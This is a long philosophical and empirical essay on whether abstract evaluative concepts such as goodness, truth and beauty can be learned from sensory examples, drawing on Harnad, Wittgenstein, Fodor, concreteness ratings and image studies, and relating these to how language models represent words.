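# Why goodness, truth and beauty resist sensory grounding, and what this means for language models

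## Concepts, word meaning and the symbol grounding problem

A concept lets someone think about a kind of thing, recognise it and follow talk about it. Some concepts are clearly tied to the senses. An adult can teach a child the word "blue" by pointing to the sky, a cup and a pair of jeans, and can correct the child who then calls a leaf blue. "Good" is harder to teach by pointing, because the adult might call a peach, a drawing and the act of sharing a toy good, but the peach and the sharing don't look, sound or taste alike. "True" and "beautiful" raise much the same difficulty. People use all these words every day, mostly without trouble, and philosophers and psychologists have long tried to explain how. Language models, which are computer programs that learn largely from written text, raise the further question of whether a program could have such concepts too.

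A category is a collection of things that people treat as one kind, and a concept is the mental counterpart that lets them sort things into it. *On abstraction* (Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli, 2020) gives the example of the table in someone's kitchen, which is one instance of the category of tables. A word's reference set, which philosophers call its extension, is everything the word applies to. For "ice", that includes every ice cube, icicle and frozen pond. The word's intension is the condition a thing has to meet to belong to the set, which for "ice" is being frozen water.

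An invariant feature is a property that all members of a category share and that distinguishes them from everything else. Having exactly three straight sides distinguishes triangles from other flat closed shapes, but having four legs doesn't distinguish horses from donkeys. Sensory grounding is the connection of a word to what it stands for through perception and action. For example, the word "garlic" is grounded for a cook, who can find garlic by its smell, peel it, and tell it from a shallot.

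A concept is abstract if its instances have no characteristic look, sound, feel, taste or smell. Justice is the standard example. A concept is evaluative if we use it to judge something as better or worse, as we do with "good", "cruel" and "beautiful". Many concepts are both, but some, such as infinity, are abstract without being evaluative.

### The symbol grounding problem

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, is the best-known statement of the problem of how words get their meaning. Harnad challenged the theory that the mind is a symbol system and that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules. In such a system, the rules apply to symbols only by their shape, and the shapes are arbitrary. The letters of "cat", for example, don't resemble a cat. A person can interpret the symbols as being about cats, but Harnad asked what could make them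 about anything for the system itself.

Harnad built on the philosopher John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room argument. Searle imagined following a computer program by hand, receiving Chinese characters and returning others, so well that a Chinese speaker would think the replies came from someone who understood Chinese. Searle still wouldn't understand Chinese, so he argued that a computer running the same program wouldn't either. Any meaning the symbols have is, in Harnad's phrase, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", much as the words in a book have meaning only for a reader.

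Harnad illustrates the symbol grounding problem with a dictionary. Suppose someone who knows no Chinese has to learn it from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Looking up one string of characters only leads to more strings. Harnad considers this difficult but possible for a person learning Chinese as a second language. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages from not much more, by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. He thinks the task is impossible for a learner with no first language, which is roughly the situation of a program that has only symbols.

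*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, a 2008 paper, makes the point more formally by treating a dictionary as a network in which each word connects to the words that define it. Because these connections run in circles, a reader can learn some new words from definitions but never the whole dictionary. At least some words need nonverbal information from outside it.

Defenders of the symbolic theory usually replied that symbols will have their meanings once they are connected to the world in the right way. Harnad thought this left nearly all of the problem unsolved, because picking out the objects and events that a word stands for is most of what a mind has to do. He doubted that plugging a camera into an otherwise finished symbol system would achieve this.

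Harnad believed the problem had a solution, and sketched one. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), which restates his problem for newer AI systems, contrasts him with Searle on this point. His solution starts from two abilities. People can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are, and they can also identify a horse as a horse. Harnad proposed that an inner copy of the sensory pattern, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina, is enough for the first ability, because the mind can lay one copy over another and register the mismatch. Identification takes more than copies, because there are endlessly many horse shapes and they shade into the shapes of mules and donkeys. The learner must filter the copies down to the invariant features that separate horses from whatever else they might be confused with. He suggested that this filtering could be done by a neural network, a program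 that adjusts the strengths of its internal connections in response to examples and corrections.

Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in this way, a learner can use them to acquire new categories through language. Someone who has never seen a zebra but has been told that it is a horse with stripes can, in principle, recognise the first one they meet. In direct grounding, a learner perceives instances of a category, acts on them and receives correction. In indirect grounding, the learner gets the category from a description, which works only if the words in the description are already grounded.

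A zebra is not really a striped horse, and anyone who relied on that formula would mistake a horse with painted stripes for a zebra. Harnad (1992), in *Connecting Object to Symbol in Modeling Cognition*, accepts this and treats categories as provisional, with learners revising them when a confusing case turns up. A more serious worry is whether every word can be grounded in the senses. "Blue" can be, because the eye can detect what blue things share. "Good" can be grounded only if its instances also share something the senses can detect, or if a chain of descriptions leads from "good" to words that are grounded in this way. Harnad records the old philosophical objection that the instances of goodness, of truth and of beauty have no shared invariants of any sort, which is the claim behind the vanishing intersections argument.

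### Measuring how abstract a word is

Psychologists usually measure how abstract a word is by asking people to rate it. The largest such study in English is Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman's *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (2014). They recruited people living in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to rate words from 1 (abstract, known through language) to 5 (concrete, known through experience). The instructions explained the scale by how one would teach a word. One can explain "couch" by pointing to a couch, "jump" by jumping, and "sweet" by giving somebody sugar. There is no simple way to demonstrate "justice", so one has to use other words that capture parts of its meaning. After cleaning, the data came from 4,237 people, with about 25 ratings for a typical word. The researchers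 kept the 37,058 single words and 2,896 two-word expressions that at least 85% of raters knew.

In the public copy of the *concreteness ratings* on Hugging Face, "acorn" scores 4.96 and the colour words "aquamarine" and "indigo" score 4.43 and 4.36, while "accuracy" scores 1.85 and "untruthfulness" 1.73. *Can you feel meaning?*, a study of spirituality and abstract words, took fifteen highly abstract words from the ratings, all scoring between 1.25 and 1.90, including "beauty", "peace", "hope" and "perfection".

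Researchers use both truth and goodness as examples of abstract concepts. Connell and Lynott (2012) give "truth" as a traditional example of an abstract word and "turquoise" as an example of a concrete one. The American Psychological Association's dictionary, quoted by Bolognesi and colleagues, illustrates a "wholly intangible" concept with "goodness" and "beauty".

A low score shows only a widely shared judgment about how one would explain a word, and the instructions had already told raters that "justice" is hard to demonstrate. Nobody asked the raters to look for something perceptible that just acts have in common.

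A low concreteness score also doesn't mean that a word has little to do with experience. "Deafening" scores 1.41 and "noisy" 1.69, although both describe what people hear. Brysbaert and colleagues told their raters to consider all the senses and bodily action, but the raters thought mainly of sight and touch. When the researchers compared concreteness with separate ratings of how strongly people experience a word through each sense, it correlated at 0.45 with vision, 0.41 with touch, about zero with taste and −0.26 with hearing, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Words for feelings can also score low. "Loving" scores 1.73 and "sailing" 4.17, although, as the researchers remark, many more of the raters are likely to have loved than sailed. This matters for "good" and "beautiful", which people might learn partly through what they feel.

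The scale may also measure more than one thing. Its scores form two clusters, one concrete and one abstract, whereas ratings on a single dimension usually cluster in the middle. Abstract words may therefore be a different kind of word, with more of some property than concrete words have, and "less perceptible" may be a poor description of them.

Abstractness and generality are different properties, though easily confused. "Furniture" is more general than "table", and furniture has no single shape, but people can see and touch every piece of it. No one can see or touch a theory, even a particular one. Bolognesi and colleagues compared concreteness ratings with a measure of how specific a word is, taken from its position in a large tree of word categories. Across more than 13,000 nouns, they found only a moderate correlation. So an explanation of how people get from "table" to "furniture" by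 leaving out detail does not automatically explain how they get to "justice".

Children seem to learn concrete words first. *Child-Directed Speech Is Semantically Constrained*, a study of how adults talk to children, cites earlier work showing that early vocabulary consists largely of concrete words. We would expect this order if direct grounding comes first and description builds on it, but we would also expect it if adults simply talked to small children about the things in front of them.

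### How a language model represents words

A language model trained only on text looks much like Harnad's dictionary learner. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) makes the comparison with the word "chair". The word can stand in for an actual chair when people talk about chairs, but text alone is as ungrounded as any other set of symbols.

To train a language model, developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's only task is to predict the next token from the ones before it. Given "she put the kettle on the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps a high one to "stove" and a tiny one to "justice". If it gave the token that actually came next the probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. The training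 procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its calculations, to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers usually then train the model further on example answers and with rewards for good responses, so that it answers questions and follows instructions.

A language model computes only with numbers. Each token enters as a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers, and passes through a series of layers. Each layer updates the vector using information from the surrounding tokens, so "bank" starts with the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan" but ends with a different one in each. The numbers at each layer are called the model's activations. To get a vector for a whole sentence, researchers often average its tokens' vectors or use the last token's vector.

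In the 1992 paper, Harnad describes an experiment with only three dimensions, which can be pictured, unlike thousands. He and two colleagues trained small neural networks on eight lines of increasing length. Some of these networks had three units in their inner layer, so they represented each line as three numbers, or a point inside a cube. The researchers first trained the network to reproduce its input, and the eight points spread out. Then they trained it to call the four shorter lines "short" and the four longer ones "long". Learning these categories generally moved the points closer together within each group and further apart between groups, until a flat plane could separate the two groups.

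Researchers look for similar arrangements in language models. A direction is a line in the activation space along which some property varies. One such property is valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant people feel or judge something to be. Subtracting the average vector of many unpleasant words from the average vector of many pleasant words gives a candidate direction for valence, *v*. If *v* is a good candidate, a new word's position along it should predict how pleasant people find that word.

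A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. The most common form takes an activation vector *h*, computes *w · h + b*, and outputs "pleasant" if the result is above zero and "unpleasant" if it is below. Researchers use human ratings as the correct answers, fitting *w* and *b* on one set of words and testing them on another. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses the Brysbaert scores for concreteness, where "bicycle" has 4.89 and "justice" 1.45, and a list of valence ratings for 13,915 words.

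A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. The probe may also have detected something merely correlated with the property, such as the topics in which pleasant words tend to appear. Steering can check whether the model uses the information. While the model is running, researchers replace *h* with *h + αv*, where *α* sets the size of the change, and observe the output. If adding the valence direction turns a lukewarm restaurant review into a glowing one, then that direction affects what the model writes. It could still be a direction for praise or politeness, and distinguishing these possibilities takes further tests.

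The comparison with the dictionary learner needs a large qualification, because developers now train the leading models on images as well as text, and on tasks in which the model uses tools to run code, search the web or operate a computer, and gets the results back. Text-only models are older systems or ones that researchers build for experiments. Philosophers disagree about whether even a text-only model's words refer to anything. *Grounded Concreteness* (2026) studies how sensitive vision-language models, which handle both images and text, are to the difference between concrete and abstract words. Images help with a word like "blue", since a captioned photograph of a blue cup does part of what an adult does by pointing at the cup for a child. A captioned photograph of something good does little to teach either a model or a child what "good" means.

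## The argument that examples of an abstract concept have nothing in common

A photograph of one good thing is a poor lesson in "good" because the next good thing may look nothing like it. The vanishing intersections argument starts from this observation and ends with a claim about how people can learn. Harnad set it out in *Vanishing Intersections* (1996), a message to his psychology students. In premises, it runs as follows:

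1. People can learn a concept from sensory examples only by detecting a sensory feature that the examples share.
2. The instances of goodness, of truth or of beauty share no sensory feature.
3. So people do not learn these concepts from sensory examples.

The name comes from a picture of overlapping circles. Each circle holds the features of one example, and the area where all the circles overlap, their intersection, holds the features that every example has. Suppose a child hears "blue" applied to the sky, a cup and a pair of jeans, and write *F* for the features of each:

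- *F*(sky) = {blue, bright, vast}
- *F*(cup) = {blue, hard, round}
- *F*(jeans) = {blue, soft, rough}

Only "blue" is on all three lists, so the intersection is {blue}, and a child who notices it has found what the word stands for. A fourth example could shrink the intersection but not enlarge it. The more varied the examples are, the more likely the intersection is to be empty.

Harnad then climbs from "blue" to more and more abstract words. His steps look like this with short feature lists:

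| Word | Some instances and their sensory features | What the lists share |
|---|---|---|
| blue | the sky (blue, bright, vast); a cup (blue, hard, round); jeans (blue, soft, rough) | blue |
| colour | blue (visible, short wavelength); green (visible, medium wavelength); red (visible, long wavelength) | visible |
| sensory quality | red (visible); loudness (audible); sourness (tasted) | nothing |
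| property | red (visible); loudness (audible); electric charge (measured with instruments) | nothing |
| good | a peach (sweet, soft, fuzzy); a drawing (flat, bright, papery); sharing a toy (moving hands, two voices) | nothing |

The problem arises even with "colour". All colours are visible, but so are shapes, so visibility doesn't distinguish colours from everything else. Sensory qualities have in common that some sense detects each of them, but no eye or ear can detect that fact. The instances also change in kind as concepts become more abstract. An instance of blue is a thing, such as the sky, whereas an instance of colour is blue itself, which is a feature of things. *To Cognize is to Categorize* (Harnad, 2005) draws the same distinction between "round", which is used to sort things, and "roundness", which is used to sort their features.

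"Good" applies to ordinary things and events, but examples of it have nothing in common. A good act can also look the same as one that isn't good. A child who hands over a toy to share it may move exactly like a child who hands it over because a bigger child has threatened him. Even if all good acts had some visible feature in common, a learner couldn't use it to tell them from bad acts if bad acts had it too.

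How much the examples of a concept have in common depends on which features one counts. One of Harnad's students compared a rickshaw with milk and found no features in common. Harnad replied in *Re: Vanishing Intersections* (1996) that both take up a finite amount of space, although the patterns they cast on the senses seem to share nothing. He added that some of a rickshaw's features are functional, and that one has to do something with the rickshaw to perceive them. The claim that good things share nothing is therefore most plausible if sensory features include only what the sense organs register immediately, and less plausible if they also include what things do when people use them.

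The argument only rules out learning "good" from sensory examples. People could still learn it from other people's descriptions.

### Recollection, language games and innate concepts

Anyone who accepts an argument like this has to explain where the concepts come from. In Plato's dialogue *Phaedo*, Socrates answers that people had them before birth. Two sticks of the same length can look equal to one person and unequal to another, but equality itself never looks unequal. Socrates argues that a person must already know what perfect equality is to notice that the sticks fall short of it. Since nobody has ever seen perfect equality, he infers that the soul knew it before birth and that seeing the sticks only reminds us of it. He extends this account, known as recollection, to beauty, goodness and justice. His argument differs from the claim that examples have nothing in common, because equal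 sticks have plenty in common but are never perfectly equal.

Ludwig Wittgenstein comes close to arguing that examples of a concept have nothing in common in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He asks what board games, card games, ball games and athletic contests share. Some have winners and losers, some are amusing, some take skill and others luck, but he finds nothing that is true of them all. Games resemble one another as members of a family do, where two may have the same build and another two the same eyes. He says we explain the word by describing a few games and adding that these and similar things are games. He recommends approaching "good" in the same way, by asking what examples we learned the word from and in what activities, which he calls language games.

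Wittgenstein thought that people learn the word "game" from examples, but he denied that the examples must share a feature. Harnad reads him as concluding that concepts are arbitrary rules that people agree to follow, but this reading leaves out the role of examples. Wittgenstein's account, in turn, doesn't explain how a learner who hears "and similar things" knows which similarities count.

Harnad attributes the argument to "Fodor and others". The American philosopher Jerry Fodor did conclude that almost all the concepts we express with single words are innate. *End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) gives "hippie", "floss" and "carburetor" as examples. But Fodor reached this conclusion through a different argument, which Laurence and Margolis (2002) reconstruct in *Radical Concept Nativism* from his writings of 1975 and 1981.

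Fodor considers a typical laboratory experiment on concept learning. The experimenter shows a learner a series of cards and asks which are "flurg", an invented word that means green. The learner may first guess that it means circular, find out that a red circle isn't flurg, and eventually settle on green. She must already have the concept of green to form the hypothesis that flurg things are green and to see which cards support it. So she has learned a new word, but Fodor doubts that she has learned a concept.

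One possible solution is that people build new concepts from old ones. Someone who has "unmarried" and "man" can test the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men without already having "bachelor". According to *50,000 Innate Concepts*, a discussion of this extreme nativism, Fodor tentatively considered the idea in 1975 but thought it hopeless by 1981, because very few words have definitions.

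Fodor's main example is the verb "to paint". Defining it as covering something with paint fails, because if a paint factory explodes and covers the spectators, nobody has painted them. Requiring an agent isn't enough, because someone who kicks over a bucket of paint and covers their new shoes hasn't painted the shoes. Requiring the agent to do it intentionally isn't enough either, because Michelangelo intentionally covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but he was painting a picture on it, not painting the ceiling. Requiring that covering the surface be the agent's main intention also fails. When Michelangelo dipped his brush, his main intention was to cover its tip with paint, but he wasn't painting the tip. Fodor saw the same pattern in philosophers' long record of failed definitions of justice and knowledge.

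Fodor also rejected the theory that concepts are prototypes, summaries of what typical members are like. A goldfish is a typical pet fish, but it is not a typical pet or a typical fish. He took this to show that prototypes don't combine the way concepts must.

Unlike the vanishing intersections argument, Fodor's doesn't require that the examples have nothing in common. It applies to the flurg cards even though they are all green, and to "carburetor" as much as to "goodness". The two arguments overlap on definitions, since a list of features that all instances and nothing else had would serve as a definition. But a concept can lack a definition even if its instances have something in common. "Red" can't be defined in simpler terms, yet red things share something that the eye can detect.

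Margolis and Laurence (2011) explain in *Learning Matters* that Fodor later took a more radical position. In *LOT 2*, he denied that people can learn even complex concepts, and held that they acquire concepts through purely biological processes. Few philosophers have followed him. Hilary Putnam objected that evolution would have had to anticipate carburettors and bureaucrats. Margolis and Laurence also reject Fodor's conclusion, but they complain that Putnam's objection doesn't identify the faulty step in Fodor's argument. They argue that people can learn a concept that has no internal structure, and that how they do so depends on what gives the concept its content.

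Harnad thinks that Fodor generalised too far from Noam Chomsky's work on grammar. Chomsky argued that children can't learn the most abstract rules of grammar by trial and error, because they don't make the relevant mistakes and so nobody corrects them, a problem known as the poverty of the stimulus. Harnad sees no such problem with "blue" or "colour", because children see many things that aren't blue and sometimes call them blue, and adults correct them.

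### Features that people use but cannot state

Harnad's main reply is that people do sort things into the right categories, so unless they do it by magic, as he puts it, the things must have shared features that make correct sorting possible. Perhaps nobody can say what those features are, but people are generally bad at explaining how they do what they do.

This argument is persuasive where something other than opinion shows who has sorted correctly. It is less persuasive for "good", because people agree about many cases but disagree about others, such as eating meat, and no later event reveals who was right. The argument also establishes less than Harnad wants. Correct sorting requires some basis, but that basis might not be how the instances look or sound. Void contracts have no characteristic look, yet a lawyer can separate them from valid ones by relying on what the contracts mean and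 what she learned at law school. Harnad explicitly assumes that all sorting has a basis in perception and action, but he would have an answer to the lawyer example. He thinks people learn the concepts of goodness, truth and beauty largely from what others tell them, much as they learn the concept of a prime number, and insists only that the descriptions eventually lead back to direct experience.

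His evidence that people can use a feature without being able to state it comes from the poultry industry. Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males soon after hatching, about a month before the males grow combs. Professional sexers look at a chick's cloaca for less than a second, and they sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts claim to have no idea, in many cases, how they decide. They learn by sexing live birds and having other experts check the results, and they say it takes years to reach their best.

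Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, looked for the feature that distinguishes male chicks from female ones. They observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area on 18 pictures. In the circled areas, they saw that a bead the size of a pinhead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed that this was the difference.

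They then gave the 18 pictures to 36 students and faculty members with no experience of the task. One group sorted the pictures, spent about a minute with an instruction sheet on where to look and what shape to look for, and sorted them again. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. Accuracy in a group that got no instructions fell from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professionals, who had worked full-time for 24 years on average, scored 72% on the same pictures.

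The novices hadn't become better sexers than the professionals. The pictures showed many rare and difficult types, and a sexer holding a live chick can press on the bead to see how its shape changes. But the correlation between how often novices and professionals got each picture right rose from 0.21 before the instructions to 0.82 afterwards. The novices now found the same pictures hard as the professionals did, which suggests that the professionals had been relying on much the same cue.

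Biederman and Shiffrar found this cue by eye, using Carlson's markings, although Harnad describes it as the product of a computer analysis. Some sexers could already partly describe it, calling males "round" and females "pointy".

The experiment supports Harnad on one point. If experts can rely on a visible feature that they struggle to describe, our failure to name a feature common to all good things doesn't prove that there is none. But the experiment gives no reason to expect one. A chick is male or female whatever the sexer thinks, and a hatchery can settle a disagreement by dissecting the bird. Nobody has found a counterpart to the bead in good acts, true statements or beautiful things.

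### Either/or features and the ugly duckling theorem

Harnad also has a reply to Wittgenstein. He told another student in 1996 that being red *or* round is a feature, just as being red and being round are. He treats family resemblances as sets of such alternatives, so that something is an X if it has feature A, or has feature B, or lacks feature C. On this view, all games do share an either/or feature.

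Wittgenstein anticipated this move and dismissed it as playing with words. He wrote that one might as well claim that something runs through a whole thread, namely the continuous overlapping of its fibres.

His impatience is understandable, because the members of any finite list share an either/or feature. Let *d*₁ be a description of the peach, *d*₂ of the drawing and *d*₃ of the children sharing the toy. Then the feature

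*D* = *d*₁ or *d*₂ or *d*₃

belongs to all three. The same recipe works for a boomerang, a headache and the city of Chicago. So in a sense it is false that good things share no feature, but this doesn't help anyone to learn "good". Someone who has memorised *D* and then hears about a man visiting his sick neighbour can't tell whether the visit is good, since it isn't on the list.

A learner needs a rule that carries over to new cases, and some either/or rules do. For example, "red or round" correctly includes a green ball nobody has seen before. People seem to manage short lists of alternatives even for things that are easy to draw. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (2026) grouped people's drawings of 344 concepts by visual similarity. A few concepts, such as the donut, had one dominant form, but the median was two and the maximum nine. A child could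 learn nine ways for something to look, but the list of ways for something to be good has no obvious end.

A rule can also fit every case so far and then fail. Harnad (1987), in *Category Induction and Representation*, imagines experienced Russian mushroom pickers who distinguish a poisonous toadstool from an edible mushroom by its spots, the only visible difference. In Russia they can safely eat the ones without spots. Then they emigrate to the United States, where the spots of one kind of toadstool can wash off in the rain, and following the same rule could kill them. Because of cases like this, Harnad regards all categories as provisional. He also admits that calling a feature either/or doesn't explain how anyone finds it.

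A defender of the vanishing intersections argument can therefore replace its premise with a more careful one: no one could learn a sensory rule, even an either/or rule, that sorts new instances of goodness correctly. The either/or reply doesn't refute this premise. Philosophers dispute whether moral words follow any describable pattern, sensory or otherwise.

A theorem by Satosi Watanabe makes the trouble with counting features precise. He called it the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story about a young swan among ducklings. Harnad illustrates it with two ducklings and a young swan standing in a row, with the swan in the middle. The ducklings are yellow and the swan isn't. For this purpose, a feature is just a way of dividing the birds into those that have it and those that don't. There are 2³ = 8 ways of doing this:

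| Birds that have the feature | An example |
|---|---|
| both ducklings | is yellow |
| left duckling and swan | stands to the left of the right duckling |
| swan and right duckling | stands to the right of the left duckling |
| left duckling only | stands at the left end |
| swan only | stands in the middle |
| right duckling only | stands at the right end |
| all three | is a bird |
| none | is a boomerang |

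The two ducklings share two features, being yellow and being a bird. The swan also shares two features with each duckling. However many things there are, every pair shares the same number of features. With *n* things there are 2ⁿ possible features, and any two things share 2ⁿ⁻² of them, because each of the other *n* − 2 things may either have or lack a shared feature. Judged by the number of shared features alone, the swan is as similar to each duckling as the ducklings are to each other.

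The swan still looks like the odd one out because people don't give all features equal weight. We notice colour and shape much more readily than relative position, and we miss many features entirely. For the same reason, a learner can follow Wittgenstein's instruction "and similar things" only if she already gives weight to roughly the same features as the teacher.

It also changes the vanishing intersections argument. Good things always share some features in the logical sense, so the argument has to be that they share none that human senses detect and give enough weight to. Whether that is true largely depends on what counts as sensing. If feeling pleasure counts, a good peach and a good drawing may have in common that both give pleasure.

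### What pictures of abstract words have in common

Researchers can check part of this claim by measuring images. Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli (2024) did this in *Unveiling the mystery of visual attributes of concrete and abstract concepts*. They chose 500 very abstract and 500 very concrete nouns from the Brysbaert concreteness ratings, with scores of 1.07 to 1.96 and 4.85 to 5.00. For each noun, they collected up to 25 images from Bing and up to 500 from a huge collection of Flickr photographs, which they searched by users' tags. A photograph tagged "courage" need not show anyone being brave, so these images show how people illustrate a word, which is only indirect evidence about the word's instances.

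The researchers described every image in nine ways. Seven were fairly basic, such as its colours, its texture and the objects a detection program found in it. The other two were vectors from neural networks, one of them a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them roughly as a language model processes tokens. For each noun, the researchers compared its images with one another and reduced the similarities to a set of numbers that reflects how varied the images are. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers alone whether the noun was abstract or concrete.

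On the Bing images, the basic descriptions together had an F1 score of 0.83, the vision transformer 0.78 and colour alone 0.76. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The combined basic descriptions worked about as well for abstract nouns (0.81) as for concrete ones (0.84). Pictures of abstract words therefore vary in a distinctive way, but they may still have something in common, because the classifier only had to recognise a pattern of variation.

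On the Flickr images, the score for the basic descriptions rose from 0.64 with 25 images per noun to 0.81 with 500, mostly because many abstract nouns had too few pictures to be included at 500. The researchers found 25 images for 498 concrete and 420 abstract nouns, but 500 images for only 463 concrete and 151 abstract ones. A program that called every noun in the second group concrete would be right three times out of four. The score for concrete nouns rose from 0.66 to 0.89, while the score for abstract nouns fell from 0.61 to 0.57. The 151 remaining abstract nouns are probably also easier to illustrate than the 349 that dropped out.

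A second experiment tested more directly whether images for the same noun look alike. For each image, Tater and colleagues found the most similar images in the same collection and counted how many belonged to the same noun. They checked the nearest 25 images, or the nearest 500 in the collection with 500 images per noun.

| Images | Description used | Same noun, abstract | Same noun, concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
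| Bing, 25 per noun | basic, combined | 0.64% | 2.14% |
| Bing, 25 per noun | vision transformer | 2.83% | 26.44% |
| Flickr, 25 per noun | basic, combined | 1.40% | 0.99% |
| Flickr, 25 per noun | vision transformer | 3.71% | 6.67% |
| Flickr, 500 per noun | basic, combined | 0.69% | 0.75% |
| Flickr, 500 per noun | vision transformer | 2.27% | 6.63% |

The vision transformer shows much more in common among pictures of concrete nouns than among pictures of abstract ones, by a factor of nine on the Bing images. Its training to recognise objects in photographs gave it some advantage with concrete nouns, although only 36 of the nouns were among its 1,000 object classes. The basic descriptions show no consistent gap, and on the smaller Flickr set they show more in common among pictures of abstract nouns.

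The figures for concrete nouns are surprisingly low. Even in the best case, almost three quarters of the images closest to a picture for one noun belong to other nouns. If failing to find a shared look showed that people can't learn a word from examples, it would also rule out many words that children plainly do learn that way. More likely, these descriptions of the images miss features that people use.

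The figures for abstract nouns are low, but 2.83% is still well above the roughly 0.1% of an image's neighbours that would belong to the same noun by chance, given 1,000 nouns with 25 images each. Some of this may come from lettering, since Tater and colleagues observe that people often illustrate words like "intention" by writing the word in the picture. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) separates icons that contain the word from icons that don't, because a model might just read the label. That study uses 1,355 abstract words that do have a standard picture, such as test tubes for chemistry. But test tubes only stand for chemistry, which a chemist can also do by working out a reaction on paper.

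Tater and colleagues also proposed five reasons why pictures of the same noun differ so much, and 13 people applied these to pairs of pictures for 18 nouns. For "banana", 12 of the 13 attributed the difference to physical context, such as whether the bananas were still on the tree. For "intention", the most common choice was that the word is hard to depict. Other pairs differed because the word has several senses ("cone"), because it is now associated with a film or television show ("office"), or because people picture the same idea differently ("equality").

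In a further test reported by Tater and colleagues, nine people wrote single words for what they saw in some of these pictures. For a picture of "banana", the most frequent answer was "banana". For a picture of "courage", which showed a skydiver, the most frequent answers were "sky" and "fly", and nobody wrote "courage".

The people in that test might have named abstract concepts if asked. *AbsVis* (Tater, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde, 2025), a follow-up study, did ask for them. For each of 675 images, five people from a pool of 220 each gave three abstract concepts. On average, only about 10% of the 15 concepts for an image came from more than one person. The count treats "calm" and "peace" as different answers, so people may have agreed more than this suggests. But the figure was nearly the same for images chosen for a concrete noun, such as "street lamp" (11.1%), as for those chosen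 for an abstract one, such as "contemplation" (9.6%).

Averaging many pictures of a word brings out more of what they share. Naber, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2025), in *Evaluating Textual and Visual Semantic Neighborhoods of Abstract and Concrete Concepts*, averaged up to 35 Bing images for each of 1,500 nouns. They then listed each noun's 25 nearest neighbours according to several image models and several text models, and measured how closely the lists from any two models matched, with 0 for chance and 1 for identical lists. For abstract nouns, the best match between two image models was 0.50, not far below the 0.58 for concrete nouns. But both models had processed the same pictures, so their lists could match without reflecting anything about the concept. Comparing image models with text models avoids this problem, and there the best match was only 0.14 for abstract nouns, against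 0.26 for concrete ones. Pictures and text group even concrete nouns quite differently, and the mismatch is greater for abstract nouns.

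## Why a set of examples does not fix a meaning

The vanishing intersections argument is about learners who meet some examples of a concept and look for what they share. Suppose instead that a learner could inspect every good act, past, present or future. The simplest theory of meaning equates a word's meaning with its reference set, the set of things it refers to, which implies that she would then know everything about the meaning of "good" as applied to acts. This theory fails, although it fits teaching by example rather well, since an adult who points at three blue things is showing a child part of a set.

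### Words that apply to the same things

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, W. V. Quine (1951) compares the phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", supposing that they apply to exactly the same animals. If a phrase's meaning were the set of things it applies to, the two phrases would mean the same, and anyone who understood both could tell by reflection that they apply to the same animals. But people would have to cut animals open to find out.

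Words for things that don't exist raise a similar problem. "Unicorn" and "dragon" both apply to nothing, and there is only one empty set, so the theory gives them the same meaning. Likewise, if no society has ever been perfectly just and no ruler perfectly wise, the theory gives "perfectly just society" and "perfectly wise ruler" the same meaning, although a reformer can want one without the other.

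Disagreement is harder still for the theory to explain. Suppose Ana thinks it is good to raise animals for food and Ben thinks it isn't. If each speaker's meaning is the set of things that the speaker calls good, then Ana and Ben mean different things by the word, so they aren't contradicting each other. But they plainly disagree. The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment extends this kind of disagreement to whole communities. A defender of the theory can reply that the meaning of "good" is the set of things that really are good, whatever anyone thinks. Ana and Ben then share a meaning, and one of them is wrong about what is in the set. But neither of them knows everything in the set, so the set can't be what they grasp when they understand the word. "True" has an extra difficulty, because the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define the set of its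 own true sentences.

In 1892, the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished a name's reference, the object it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that object. "The Evening Star" presents a bright body in the western sky after sunset, and "the Morning Star" presents one in the east before dawn. Both names refer to Venus, but their senses differ, so "the Evening Star is the Morning Star" reports an astronomical discovery and "the Evening Star is the Evening Star" doesn't. An expression can also have a sense without a reference, as "the largest whole number" does. Quine draws a parallel distinction for general terms, between what a term means and what it is true of.

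This shows that meaning involves more than reference, but it doesn't show when two expressions have the same sense. Quine thought nobody had a good account of this. Dictionaries don't provide one, because a lexicographer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is recording that people already use the two expressions alike. Quine suspected that philosophers could do without meanings as objects and instead study which expressions are synonymous, although he found even synonymy hard to explain.

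### Reference sets in other possible situations

Rudolf Carnap offered a more exact account of meaning in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947). In the form that later philosophers gave it, an intension is a function *I* that assigns a reference set to every possible situation *s*:

*I*(*s*) = everything the word would apply to in *s*

This makes precise the earlier description of an intension as a condition. Being frozen water picks out one set of things in the actual situation and a much larger set in a situation where the oceans have frozen over. The two phrases about hearts and kidneys now have different intensions, because evolution could have produced animals with hearts and no kidneys. "Unicorn" and "dragon" also have different intensions, because they pick out different sets in any situation with dragons but no unicorns.

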